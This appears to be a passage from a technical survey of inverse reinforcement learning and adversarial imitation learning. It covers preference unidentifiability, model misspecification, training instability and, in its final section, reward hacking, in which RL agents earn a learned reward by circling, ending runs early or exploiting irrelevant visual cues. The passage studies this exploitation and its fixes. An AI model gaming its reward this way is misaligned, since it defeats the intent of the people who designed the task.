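Could an algorithm learn the biases from the behaviour as well? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't do so from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A player who brakes before every bend fits at least four pairs:

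- The player wants to win and always picks the best action.
- The player wants to lose and always picks the worst action for that goal.
- The player wants nothing and brakes by reflex.
- The player gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and looks only one step ahead.

Every possible reward fits the observed policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. Watching the player on more tracks doesn't help, because this is true even when the player's action in every state is known.

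When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest one for a fitting pair. A few more lines of code turn the policy into the reflex pair or the one-step pair, so both are among the simplest explanations. Simplicity also can't separate a reward from its negative, because a program that picks the lowest value is about as long as one that picks the highest.

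They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is longer than these degenerate ones, since it has to record how strong each bias is and when it applies. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language to favour any answer. But the argument about the negative reward doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to tell whether the player wants to win or lose.

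AIRL avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. Its single-step function f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) resembles the one-step pair, because an agent that maximised f plus entropy without looking ahead would reproduce the demonstrator. AIRL instead treats f as an advantage. This requires the demonstrator to be soft-optimal and to look ahead, which the demonstrations can't confirm.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, and they don't think their result is a reason to despair. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. For a racing game, one such assumption is that players mostly try to win. That would rule out the second pair on the list, but a general account of what people want would need many more assumptions.

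Data other than behavior can help show what a demonstrator wants. In one example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter her opponent and expect to lose. Her decision procedure could show which, because she would estimate the odds from her cards in the first case and from her opponent's confidence in the second. But we would first have to know what the parts of the procedure stand for, which is hard if the procedure is in a human brain.

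We could also ask people to compare outcomes. Their answers are behaviour too, so a person with a reversed planner would give reversed answers. We would still have to assume that people mean what they answer, but this is easier to accept than assuming that they drive soft-optimally. Another option is for an algorithm to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and ran into significant practical difficulties.

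### How wrong can the model be?

Whatever model of the demonstrator a designer accepts, its details will be wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors are harmless with unlimited data. They assume that the algorithm settles on a reward that would produce the observed policy if its model of the demonstrator were correct, then compare this reward with the true one.

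| Error in the model | What the theorems guarantee |
|---|---|
| How random the demonstrator is | The learned reward ranks all policies correctly |
| Which mistakes the demonstrator makes, if the best action in each state is still the most common (Boltzmann model only) | The learned reward has the correct optimal policies |
| The discount rate | Nothing, even for a tiny error |
| The dynamics | Nothing, even for a tiny error |

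Misjudging how random the demonstrator is changes only the scale of the learned reward. If the demonstrator is twice as random as the algorithm assumes, the learned reward is half as large as it should be, but the ranking of policies stays the same.

The second row applies to the *Boltzmann-rational* model, which resembles the soft-optimal one. Action probabilities again rise exponentially with long-run value, but this value assumes perfect play from the next step on, whereas a soft-optimal demonstrator expects to keep choosing partly at random and gets an entropy bonus for it. This difference can reverse which reward we infer to be larger from the same behaviour. Suppose that going left leads to a room with one button, going right leads to a room with ten equally good buttons, and the demonstrator goes right 60% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, each button on the right must give log(0.6/0.4)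 = 0.41 more reward than the one on the left. Under the soft-optimal model, the choice among ten buttons adds log 10 = 2.30 to the value of going right, so the button on the left must give 1.90 more reward than each button on the right.

AIRL uses the soft-optimal model, so the guarantee in the second row doesn't apply to it. Skalse and Abate found no equally simple description of the errors the soft-optimal model tolerates. The assumption that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal tolerates no errors.

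The result for the discount rate follows from potential shaping. Suppose the demonstrator discounts by γ₂ and the algorithm assumes γ₁. The algorithm can't detect a shaping term γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Under the demonstrator's γ₂, this term leaves a remainder of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), which can change which policy is best. If the discount rates differ by 0.001 and the potential is 10,000 in some state, moving to that state leaves a remainder of size 10.

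*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between rewards in a way that ignores shaping, redistribution and scale. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, however small, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between them.

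This is a worst case, and it can require very large rewards that nearly cancel. In a more ordinary example, the error still grows quickly with delay. A demonstrator with γ = 0.99 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a prize of 2.7 after 100 steps. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.98 infers a reward of 7.5 for the prize. If a new road later brings the prize within one step, an agent trained on this reward gives up an immediate reward of 5 to get it, which the demonstrator wouldn't do. With a delay of 10 steps instead of 100, the algorithm would have overestimated the prize by only 11%.

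The demonstrator, as well as the programmer, can be wrong about the dynamics. Suppose a driver takes an icy shortcut that saves 1 unit of time, believing that the risk of a crash is 1%. The choice makes sense if the driver considers a crash less bad than losing 100 units of time. If the true risk is 20% and the algorithm assumes that the driver knows this, it infers that the driver considers a crash less bad than losing 5 units.

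Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. A demonstrator who goes left 51% of the time is hard to distinguish from one who goes left 49% of the time, but the two have opposite preferences. The reversal is less serious if the demonstrator is nearly indifferent, because choosing the wrong direction loses little reward, and more serious if the demonstrator has a strong preference but is very careless. The distance Skalse and Abate use to compare rewards ignores scale, so it counts reversing even a small preference as a total failure.

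Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the form of the reward may remove many of the cases in which a wrong model of the demonstrator leads to large errors. AIRL restricts it by making g(s) depend only on the state, but if the discount rate is wrong, there may be no state-only reward that fits the demonstrations. They also report more encouraging experimental evidence from Chan and colleagues, who found large errors when the model of the demonstrator was wrong, but smaller ones as the model improved.

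### Paying for luck

The original maximum entropy model goes wrong when outcomes are random, as in the example of the safe road and the shortcut, which Gleave and Toyer call RiskyPath. The shortcut is equally likely to lead to the goal, worth 1, or the bad state, worth −100. Gleave and Toyer explain that under this model an agent can in effect choose to be lucky in exchange for a lower reward. Choosing an outcome with probability ½ reduces the reward by log 2 ≈ 0.69, however bad the alternative is.

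If good luck is worth more than this 0.69 penalty, the model assigns the risky shortcut a higher value than the safe road. Suppose the shortcut also saves time worth an extra 1. Its value under the model is then 2 − 0.69 = 1.31, compared with 1 for the safe road. A soft-optimal agent using these values takes the shortcut 58% of the time and ends up in the bad state in 29% of its runs. Its average reward is about −28, compared with 1 if it always took the safe road.

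The same flaw distorts an inferred reward. If the goal is worth the same by either road, shortcut runs that reach it always have half the weight of the safe road, even with an infinite penalty on the bad state, so the model can never predict the safe road in more than two-thirds of runs. A careful demonstrator takes the safe road almost every time, and the algorithm can fit this behavior only by giving that road a reward of its own. An agent trained on this reward may keep using the safe road even after someone makes the shortcut safe. Guided cost learning has the same flaw. The causal entropy model avoids it by averaging over the shortcut's two outcomes, which gives the original shortcut a value of −49.5.

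### Demonstrators who see more than the agent

Copying requires the agent to have the information that the demonstrator acted on, though the demonstrator need not be rational. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study demonstrators who know something that stays fixed during a run and that the agent can only work out gradually. Cloned driving policies often just repeat their last steering or braking action when they are given a record of their past observations and actions to make up for the missing information. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*.

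They explain it with a game in which one of five levers is correct in each run. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but gets unreliable feedback after every pull. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the feedback is accurate 80% of the time. The learner picks a lever at random, gets lever A, and receives negative feedback. This should make A only a quarter as likely as lever B to be correct. But a clone has learned from recordings in which the expert made every pull. An expert is 36 times as likely to pull A when A is correct as when B is, and the clone treats its own random pull as the same kind of evidence. Its odds therefore become 36 × ¼ = 9 to 1 in favour of A over B. Each further pull of A with negative feedback multiplies the odds by 9.

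If the expert were right only half the time, a pull would count 4 to 1 in favor of the arm pulled and cancel the negative feedback. This explains why Swamy and colleagues found a sharp boundary between settings where the clone learned and those where it latched. They ran 100 trials of 2,000 pulls for each setting. Where the clone latched, it was right in about one run in five, no better than chance. A learner that treated its own pulls as uninformative matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

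For methods that practise in the environment, including GAIL, early mistakes provably need not hurt performance in the long run if the history eventually reveals what the demonstrator knew and both the policy and the discriminator can use that history. With cloning, early errors can keep adding up.

Their control experiments test only part of this. In one, a simulated robot had to run at a target speed. The expert knew that speed, but the learner was told only whether it was too fast or too slow. In another, the learner found out the target speed only at step 200. Adding the last five steps of history made cloning worse on both tasks but did not sharply reduce DAgger's performance. The researchers did not test GAIL, and they used only four runs per method. The results support the latching explanation, but they do not yet show that GAIL overcomes latching in practice.

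Sometimes the history never contains the missing information. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns when the recordings contain only video. It offers an algorithm that determines whether imitation is possible in such cases. If a horn leaves no trace in the video, the agent can't learn when to brake for it. An IRL algorithm may also wrongly infer that the driver likes braking at that spot.

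### Demonstrations of mixed quality

Large collections of demonstrations usually come from several people of differing skill. If experts drive 80 of 100 laps and score 100 on each, while novices drive the other 20 and score 20 on each, a policy that copies the collection perfectly will average 84. GAIL can't improve on this by itself. If its policy starts to drive only like the experts, novice driving becomes rare in the policy's runs but not in the recordings, so the discriminator gives novice driving a higher reward.

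A policy that can copy only one of the groups copies the larger one, which may not be the better one. With 80 expert laps and 20 novice laps, the reverse KL divergence is log(1/0.8) = 0.22 for copying only the experts and log(1/0.2) = 1.61 for copying only the novices. With 80 novice laps and 20 expert laps, the values would swap, and the policy would copy the novices.

Inferring a reward can work better than copying, but the inferred reward may still be distorted. Suppose the experts take the best line 95% of the time through both an easy bend and a hard one, while the novices match them in the easy bend but take the best line only 20% of the time in the hard one. In the collection with 80 expert laps, the best line appears 95% of the time in the easy bend and 80% in the hard one. The corresponding differences in value are 2.94 and 1.39, so a mistake in the hard bend seems less than half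 as bad, although the experts care equally about both.

Under the Boltzmann model, the learned reward still has the correct optimal policy as long as the best action is the most common one in every state. If there are only two lines through the hard bend, this holds until novices drive almost 60% of the laps. Up to that point, an agent trained on the reward could drive better than the average demonstrator. Beyond it, the inferred preference in the hard bend reverses. A label showing who drove each lap would let the programmer remove the novices' laps before training.

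## Why is the training unstable, and what helps?

The results on copying behaviour and recovering a reward describe the point where the policy and the discriminator are each at their best against the other. Training often doesn't reach that point. An agent may improve for a while and then get worse, or learn nothing until someone finds the right settings.

### How the game goes wrong

One cause is that the reward function changes during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the data change as the policy changes, but the reward function stays the same. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, point out that a learned reward adds a second source of change. Many of these algorithms also train a critic to predict returns, and its predictions become outdated whenever the discriminator learns. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters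 for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, saw the effect when they started training from a behavioural clone, as Ho and Ermon had suggested. The clone usually got worse quickly, because the critic and discriminator that guided its first updates still had random weights. In most tasks, starting from the clone helped very little overall.

A discriminator can also become too accurate to give a useful reward. When D is close to 0, the reward −log(1 − D) is nearly flat, like the basic loss of an image generator. The reward log D − log(1 − D) still differs by 0.69 between D = 0.001 and D = 0.002, but the action with the higher reward may not be the better one. For example, if the demonstrator steers at 0 degrees and the policy at 20, a discriminator that only checks whether the angle is above 10 degrees makes no mistakes. It gives 19 degrees the same score as 20, so the policy gets no signal about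 which way to turn.

The discriminator may memorise the demonstrations if there are only a few. If the programmer keeps every twentieth step of eleven 1,000-step runs, the demonstrations contain only 550 state-action pairs. A large network can score those pairs high and everything else low, including good driving that isn't in the recordings. The programmer could detect this by scoring a few demonstrations that the discriminator hasn't trained on.

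Finally, the two networks can cycle without converging. Suppose a demonstrator always steers at 0 degrees, a policy steers at x degrees, and a discriminator with a single weight w gives a reward of w·x. The discriminator lowers the reward for whatever the policy does, so w changes by −0.1x per round. The policy then changes to increase its reward, so x changes by 0.1w. If training starts at x = 1 and w = 0, x reaches 0 after about 16 rounds. By then w is close to −1, which pushes x on to about −1. After about 63 rounds in total, x is back near 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

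### What the remedies do

A *gradient penalty* adds a term to the discriminator's loss that grows with the slope of its output, which is how fast the output changes with the input. In the steering game, the slope is w. A penalty of ½w² changes the discriminator's update to −0.1(x + w), and the swings halve about every 13 rounds until the steering settles at 0. The penalty also rules out the sharp line at 10 degrees and makes it harder for the discriminator to give each memorised pair its own isolated peak.

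*Spectral normalisation* limits the slope through the weights. It divides each layer's weight matrix by the most that matrix can stretch an input. If two layers can stretch a difference between inputs by factors of 5 and 4, together they can stretch it by up to 20. After normalisation the limit is 1, if the functions between the layers don't stretch anything either. The Wasserstein distance requires this limit, which allows the score to differ between steering errors of 1 degree and 20 degrees.

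*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) limits how much information the discriminator receives. An encoder turns each input x into a random code z, and the discriminator classifies the code. The loss includes a penalty, with weight β, on the average KL divergence between the code's distribution and a fixed normal distribution. This average is an upper bound on the information that z carries about x. In an even mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, telling them apart without error takes one bit, so a tighter limit forces mistakes. With half a bit, for example, any classifier gets at least 11% of the mixture wrong. The algorithm raises β when the information exceeds the limit and lowers β when the information is below it. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the inputs is a simpler version of the idea, but the noise may have no effect if the distributions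 of demonstrations and policy samples are far apart.

The test used a simulated humanoid that had to copy a single motion-capture clip. The table gives the average error in joint angles, in radians.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL, noise on inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
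| Information limit | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Information limit and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The information limit helped most with the acrobatic skills and made little difference to running once GAIL had a gradient penalty. Each method had only three training runs, but most of the gaps between methods are large.

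The evidence that the limit also makes the learned reward more reusable is mixed. Peng and colleagues added it to AIRL, learned a reward in a maze with two inner walls, and trained new policies on that reward in the mirrored maze. Plain AIRL scored −0.2 and the version with the limit scored 74.0. Adding a gradient penalty as well raised the score to 156.5, about the same as the demonstrator. But a version with the random encoder and no limit scored 62.3. That score and the 74.0 each varied by more than 30 between runs, so most of the gain from −0.2 to 74.0 may come from the encoder. In a simpler maze, removing the limit clearly lowered the score.

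Replaying old samples to the discriminator, as AIRL does, helps it keep penalising mistakes that the policy no longer makes, but also biases the reward. In the earlier example, the demonstrator goes left 80% of the time. If the policy now does the same but the stored runs go left only 60% of the time on average, the best discriminator gives left D = 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 and right D = 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. The reward therefore keeps pushing the policy to the left after it has matched the demonstrator, until newer runs outnumber the old ones.

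A programmer can also slow the discriminator by lowering its learning rate, or add a gate that pauses its updates while its accuracy is too high. Language model training uses gates and replay too. These measures keep the discriminator from becoming too accurate, but they can leave it too weak to give the policy a useful training signal.

*Off-policy* reinforcement learning reuses old runs to train the policy. When the discriminator changes, the algorithm can still use the stored states and actions by scoring them again with the latest version. Reusing runs greatly reduces the amount of new practice the policy needs, but it doesn't stop the two networks from cycling.

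### A comparison of half a million agents

By 2021 there were many such remedies, but researchers had rarely tested them together. Orsini and colleagues at Google built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and used it to train over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five tasks used simulated walking and running robots, and the other five each combined a hand-manipulation problem with a set of demonstrations. People provided the demonstrations for two of the manipulation tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, and a trained agent produced them for the other eight tasks.

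The researchers first trained more than 120,000 agents, each with randomly chosen values for 57 settings. They then removed the clearly bad options and trained at least 250,000 more agents. For each option, such as one type of regulariser, they reported the 95th percentile of performance among the agents that used it. This is roughly what a user would get from trying 13 random combinations of the other settings and keeping the best.

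Papers rarely focus on some of the choices that mattered most. Rescaling the observations often had a bigger effect than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. The discount rate was also among the most important settings. Off-policy algorithms needed far less practice than PPO, a simplified successor to TRPO that learns almost entirely from fresh runs.

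Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard methods from supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty. On the four easiest robots, agents did very well without any regulariser. But without one, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, which suggests that slowing the discriminator's learning can have the same effect as a regulariser.

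Two designs from earlier work did poorly in the study. FAIRL's reward performed much worse than the others, mainly with off-policy algorithms. Orsini and colleagues suspect the cause is its exponential term, which can become huge. AIRL's log π term also hurt performance, mostly because it worked badly with SAC, an off-policy algorithm. That term is meant to make the reward reusable, but the study didn't measure reusability.

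With human demonstrations, several of these conclusions changed. Regularisation mattered more, and discriminators did better when they were smaller, had lower learning rates and did not receive the demonstrator's actions as input. AIRL's reward was best for demonstrations from trained agents, but −log(1 − D) was best for human ones.

Orsini and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent couldn't match the people exactly. People sometimes paused to think and could stop when they considered the task done, whereas the agent always had to run for 200 steps. AIRL's reward minimises the reverse KL divergence, which is infinite if the policy spends even 1% of its time in states that the demonstrator never visits, while the same 1% adds only about 0.007 to GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on two tasks, both with the same mismatch in episode length.

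The study also used the true reward to decide which settings were best. Someone who uses imitation because they have no reward can't choose the best of 13 agents this way, so the published scores are optimistic for them.

### What changed after 2021

Arulkumaran and Lillrank published a less favourable comparison two months later. They gave each method the same tuning budget and trained five policies per task. Generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL) replaces the discriminator with a fixed measure of similarity. The reward for each step is its average similarity to the demonstrations minus its average similarity to the policy's own steps.

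| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |

Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommend trying non-adversarial methods first. Yet Orsini and colleagues got excellent results with adversarial methods on similar robots. The results probably differ mainly because of the reinforcement learning algorithm. Arulkumaran and Lillrank used PPO throughout, and on Walker2D it scored only 536 even with the true reward. So their results count against GAIL with PPO more than against adversarial training in general. GMMIL has a drawback too, because it compares every step with every stored step, and it used over 10 gigabytes of memory.

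Later researchers also revisited the discriminator's design. The 2021 study found that a plain network with one hidden layer was enough. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the discriminator from a flow-matching model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic state-action pairs. The model's error on a pair shows how unusual that pair is. The discriminator compares the model's error when it treats the pair as a demonstration with its error when it treats the pair as the policy's own.

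The same model also generates an expert-like action for each state the policy visits, and a second loss pulls the policy towards that action. This resembles DAgger, with a learned model replacing the human expert. The second signal doesn't depend on a reward, so it can keep the policy close to the demonstrations when the discriminator is unreliable. Wan and colleagues report that the method beat strong baselines on six navigation, manipulation and locomotion benchmarks, and that neither signal alone did as well.

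The paper's explanation of why the discriminator stays stable is less convincing. It says that dividing the errors by a temperature of 0.1 keeps D away from 0 and 1, but this multiplies the difference between them by ten. If the two errors differ by 0.5, D is 0.62 without the temperature and 0.993 with it. The stability seems more likely to come from the generated actions.

### A healthy loss and poor play

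In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) show that the discriminator's loss provides little information. They trained GAIL with PPO in a simulation of a robot that plays Klask, a tabletop game in which two players each move a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. A gate froze the discriminator when its accuracy on the policy's samples rose above 75%.

A discriminator loss near log 2 = 0.693 can mean that the policy has matched the demonstrations or that the discriminator has learned almost nothing, since a discriminator that answers 0.5 to everything has this loss. Here the discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55% and 60% and its average loss was about 0.68, which looked good, but the policy mostly drifted passively towards the centre. Its own peg ended up in its goal in 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for a clone.

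To see what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took recorded situations and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The raw score fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had learned to associate staying near the ball with good play. The expert agent had been rewarded for this during training. But the score varied only between 0.09 and 0.00, which corresponds to D between 0.52 and 0.50, so the reward −log(1 − D) differs by less than 0.05 between being near the ball and being far from it.

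It's unclear whether this narrow range caused the poor play. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while GAIL's policy could use up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues caution that the discriminator may have told the policy from the expert by speed alone. That would be odd given the discriminator's accuracy, because a speed threshold would have been right almost every time. Perhaps the gate kept the discriminator too weak, or the policy reached full speed only late in training.

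Despite this failure, GAIL outscored the clone in direct matches by about 1.36 goals to 1. Each method was represented by only one trained policy, so another training run might give a different result. Raising the number of recorded steps from 80,000 to 5 million made the clone better at predicting the expert's actions but didn't bring its play closer to the expert's.

### What the convergence proofs guarantee

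Ho and Ermon's objective is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the reward. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) note in *IQ-Learn* that this objective has exactly one solution if the regulariser is strongly convex. But training may not find that solution. The steering game is also convex in one variable and concave in the other, and its only solution is x = 0 and w = 0, yet the players circle around it.

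The standard guarantee for adversarial training requires small policy steps and an optimal discriminator in every round. Arenz and Neumann's result for AIRL makes the same assumption about the discriminator. In practice, programmers deliberately avoid an optimal discriminator by training it only a little each time, because an optimal one gives a flat signal.

Another kind of proof concerns the average over all rounds. In the steering game, x averages about 0 over a full cycle, even though it never settles there. If the agent picks one of its past policies at random before each run, its average steering, which is all this discriminator can measure, matches the demonstrator's.

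Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a result of this type for a method called SMILING in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*. The loss relative to the demonstrator consists of a term that grows only linearly with the length of the run and a term that shrinks when either the demonstrator's or the learner's results vary little. The proof assumes that reinforcement learning finds a nearly optimal policy in every round and that the networks can represent the required functions accurately. It covers a random mixture of all the policies from training, whereas users normally keep a single one.

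As with image generators, none of these guarantees covers ordinary gradient steps on the weights of two neural networks.

### Removing the game

IQ-Learn removes one of the two players. For a soft-optimal agent, the long-run values Q(s, a) determine the policy and the state values V(s). They also determine the reward, which is Q(s, a) − γV(s′) averaged over next states. One network for Q can therefore replace the separate policy and reward. Training solves

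maximise over Q: E_demonstrator[φ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))] − (1 − γ)·E_start[V(s₀)],

where s₀ is the first state of a run and φ is a concave function that comes from the regulariser, such as φ(r) = r − αr² for a penalty on large rewards.

In the problem with one state, two actions, no future steps and no penalty, this becomes 0.8·Q(left) + 0.2·Q(right) − log(exp Q(left) + exp Q(right)). It is largest when Q(left) exceeds Q(right) by 1.39, which makes the policy go left 80% of the time. Training can't cycle here because no second network is trained against Q.

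Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in Q when states and actions are finite and Q can be any function. With continuous actions, the sum over actions in V becomes an integral that is too hard to compute, so the algorithm again trains a separate policy network. Wu and colleagues add that IQ-Learn can do badly when transitions are random or when Q is more complicated than the reward. In a maze, for example, the reward may depend only on the goal, while Q depends on every wall. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still chose IQ-Learn as a representative way to learn a reward from demonstrations, citing the instability of adversarial training.

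SMILING keeps the game but makes the second player's task easier. It trains one network on the demonstrated states to predict the noise the program added to them, and another to do the same for states from the policy's runs. The penalty for a state is the first network's error minus the second's. Suppose the kart is on the grass, where the demonstrator never drove. The first network's error might be 1.5 and the second's 0.9, for a penalty of 0.6. On the racing line, both errors might be 0.9, for a penalty of zero. Each network solves an ordinary regression problem with known answers, so neither can reduce its error by sharply separating the two groups of states.

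Wu and colleagues compared SMILING with DAC, an off-policy relative of GAIL, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and network size for both. They also tested IQ-Learn and cloning. Every method except cloning saw only the demonstrator's states. SMILING beat the others on five of six tasks, with five training runs per method. On a simulated running robot, DAC learned faster at first, but its performance began to swing widely after 2 million steps. This is good evidence that regression is more stable than classification, although researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

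### Reducing the cost of practice

Other methods keep the discriminator but need less reinforcement learning. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that most of the search through a large tree of choices is unnecessary. In its example, the expert always goes left. In each round, the learned reward may also assign 1 to some other endpoint by mistake, and an agent that has to maximise this reward must search the whole tree to find that endpoint. The agent could match the expert by considering only behaviour close to the expert's.

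*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids the search by starting practice from states in the demonstrations. If the agent starts one step before the end, it has only two actions to compare. The paper proves that the usual approach can need exponentially more practice as the run gets longer, while its own algorithms need only a polynomial amount per round. In the worst case, however, their errors grow with the square of the run length, as they can in cloning. The paper's practical algorithm, FILTER, therefore mixes starts from demonstration states with ordinary ones. The method requires resetting the environment to recorded states, which is easy in most simulators but much harder on a real road.

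Hybrid IRL, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead trains the policy on a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrations. Similarly, *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds the expert's transitions to the learner's store of experience, so the learner can learn about valuable states before reaching them itself. It also uses the expert's next action when estimating the value of the expert's states. The paper reports much faster learning on standard simulated robots. In tests reported in *The Virtues of Pessimism*, an agent with expert samples in its store reached 90% of the expert's performance after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps of practice, depending on the robot.

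Orsini and colleagues had found almost no benefit from replaying expert data, and on the humanoid even one expert step for every 256 of the agent's own hurt performance. They suspected that the discriminator had memorised the demonstrations and was rewarding those steps too highly. The newer methods may work better because they use different algorithms and proportions of expert data, but they would be vulnerable to the same error if their learned reward overfits.

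## How can the agent earn the learned reward without doing the task?

Training can run smoothly and still produce a useless agent if the learned reward is high for the wrong behavior. Reinforcement learning increases the reward by any means the environment allows, whether or not the agent does what the demonstrator was trying to do. Earning the reward without doing the task is called *exploitation*, or reward hacking. Sometimes this happens because the discriminator has learned the wrong distinction, but the agent can also exploit a discriminator that classifies perfectly.

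### Staying too long or leaving too early

Because the reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, longer runs tend to earn more. Suppose the demonstrator finishes a short lap in ten steps, with no discounting. An agent that drives exactly like the demonstrator gets D = 0.5 at each step and earns 6.9 in total. An agent that wanders around the track for a hundred steps, getting D = 0.3 at each, earns 35.7.

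With log D, the reward at every step is negative, so the agent can get a higher total by ending the run early. Driving like the demonstrator now earns a total of −6.9, while driving off the edge of the track after one step at D = 0.05 earns −3.0.

AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. But the discriminator easily recognises an untrained policy, so D starts low and most early rewards are negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that AIRL agents commonly learn to end their runs early for this reason.

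They also give an example with a start, a middle state and a goal. The demonstrator goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The agent goes to the middle and back to the start before following the same route. The step from start to middle makes up half of the steps in both runs, so the best discriminator gives it D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps but a quarter of the agent's, which gives D = 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. The step back never occurs in the demonstrations, so it has a reward of 0. With γ = 0.99, the agent's run earns 2.44 in total, more than the 1.78 for the demonstrator's run.

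Retraining the discriminator hardly helps. However many detours the agent makes, moving from start to middle still accounts for half of its steps, so the reward for that step stays at 0.69. The reward for reaching the goal rises as the agent reaches it less often, but only with the logarithm of the number of detours. The agent would have to make about 10^15 detours per run before going straight to the goal earned more reward than circling forever.

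Ho and Ermon's derivation doesn't have this problem, because the final state that follows a finished run counts towards the occupancy measure. Ordinary implementations, including AIRL's, leave that state out, which amounts to giving it a reward of zero. Kostrikov and colleagues append the final state to the demonstrations and to the agent's runs, and give the discriminator an extra input that is 1 after a run has ended and 0 before. The discriminator can then learn a reward for having finished.

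Suppose every run in the lap example lasts until step 100, and an agent that finishes early stays in the final state. That state is common in the demonstrations, but the wandering agent never reaches it. If D = 0.9 in the final state, an agent that finishes the lap in ten steps earns 6.9 for the lap and 90 × 2.30 for the remaining steps, or 214 in total. Wandering still earns 35.7.

The fix also works when the reward is log D. An agent that drives off the track spends 99 steps in the final state, compared with the demonstrator's 90, so D in that state is 90/189 = 0.476. With the fix, driving off the track earns a total reward of −76.4, which is worse than the −73.7 for driving properly.

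Kostrikov and colleagues showed that an always-positive reward can help an agent even when the discriminator has learned nothing. They trained a policy on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls, using the reward −log(1 − D) from an untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 for everything. The policy scored around 1,000, about a third of the demonstrator's score and better than behavioural cloning. This reward contains no information from the demonstrations and gives the agent 0.69 for each step it stays upright. Some of GAIL's advantage over cloning on Hopper may therefore come from its reward always being positive, though not all of it, since GAIL matched the demonstrator there.

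The same positive sign is harmful when the agent should finish quickly. In another test, a simulated arm had to reach a block or push one block up against another. With −log(1 − D) and no learned reward for the final state, the agent failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations. When the final state also had a learned reward, the agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. A programmer who omits that reward can still choose the sign that suits the task, but that choice tells the agent part of the true reward.

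### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

A discriminator can separate demonstrations from the agent's runs by anything that differs between them, including the lighting. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, with simulated robot arms and a discriminator that used camera images. At the start of training, the discriminator can use relevant cues, such as whether the gripper is holding the block, or irrelevant ones, such as the gripper's colour. As the agent gets better at the task, the relevant cues become less informative and the discriminator relies more on the irrelevant ones.

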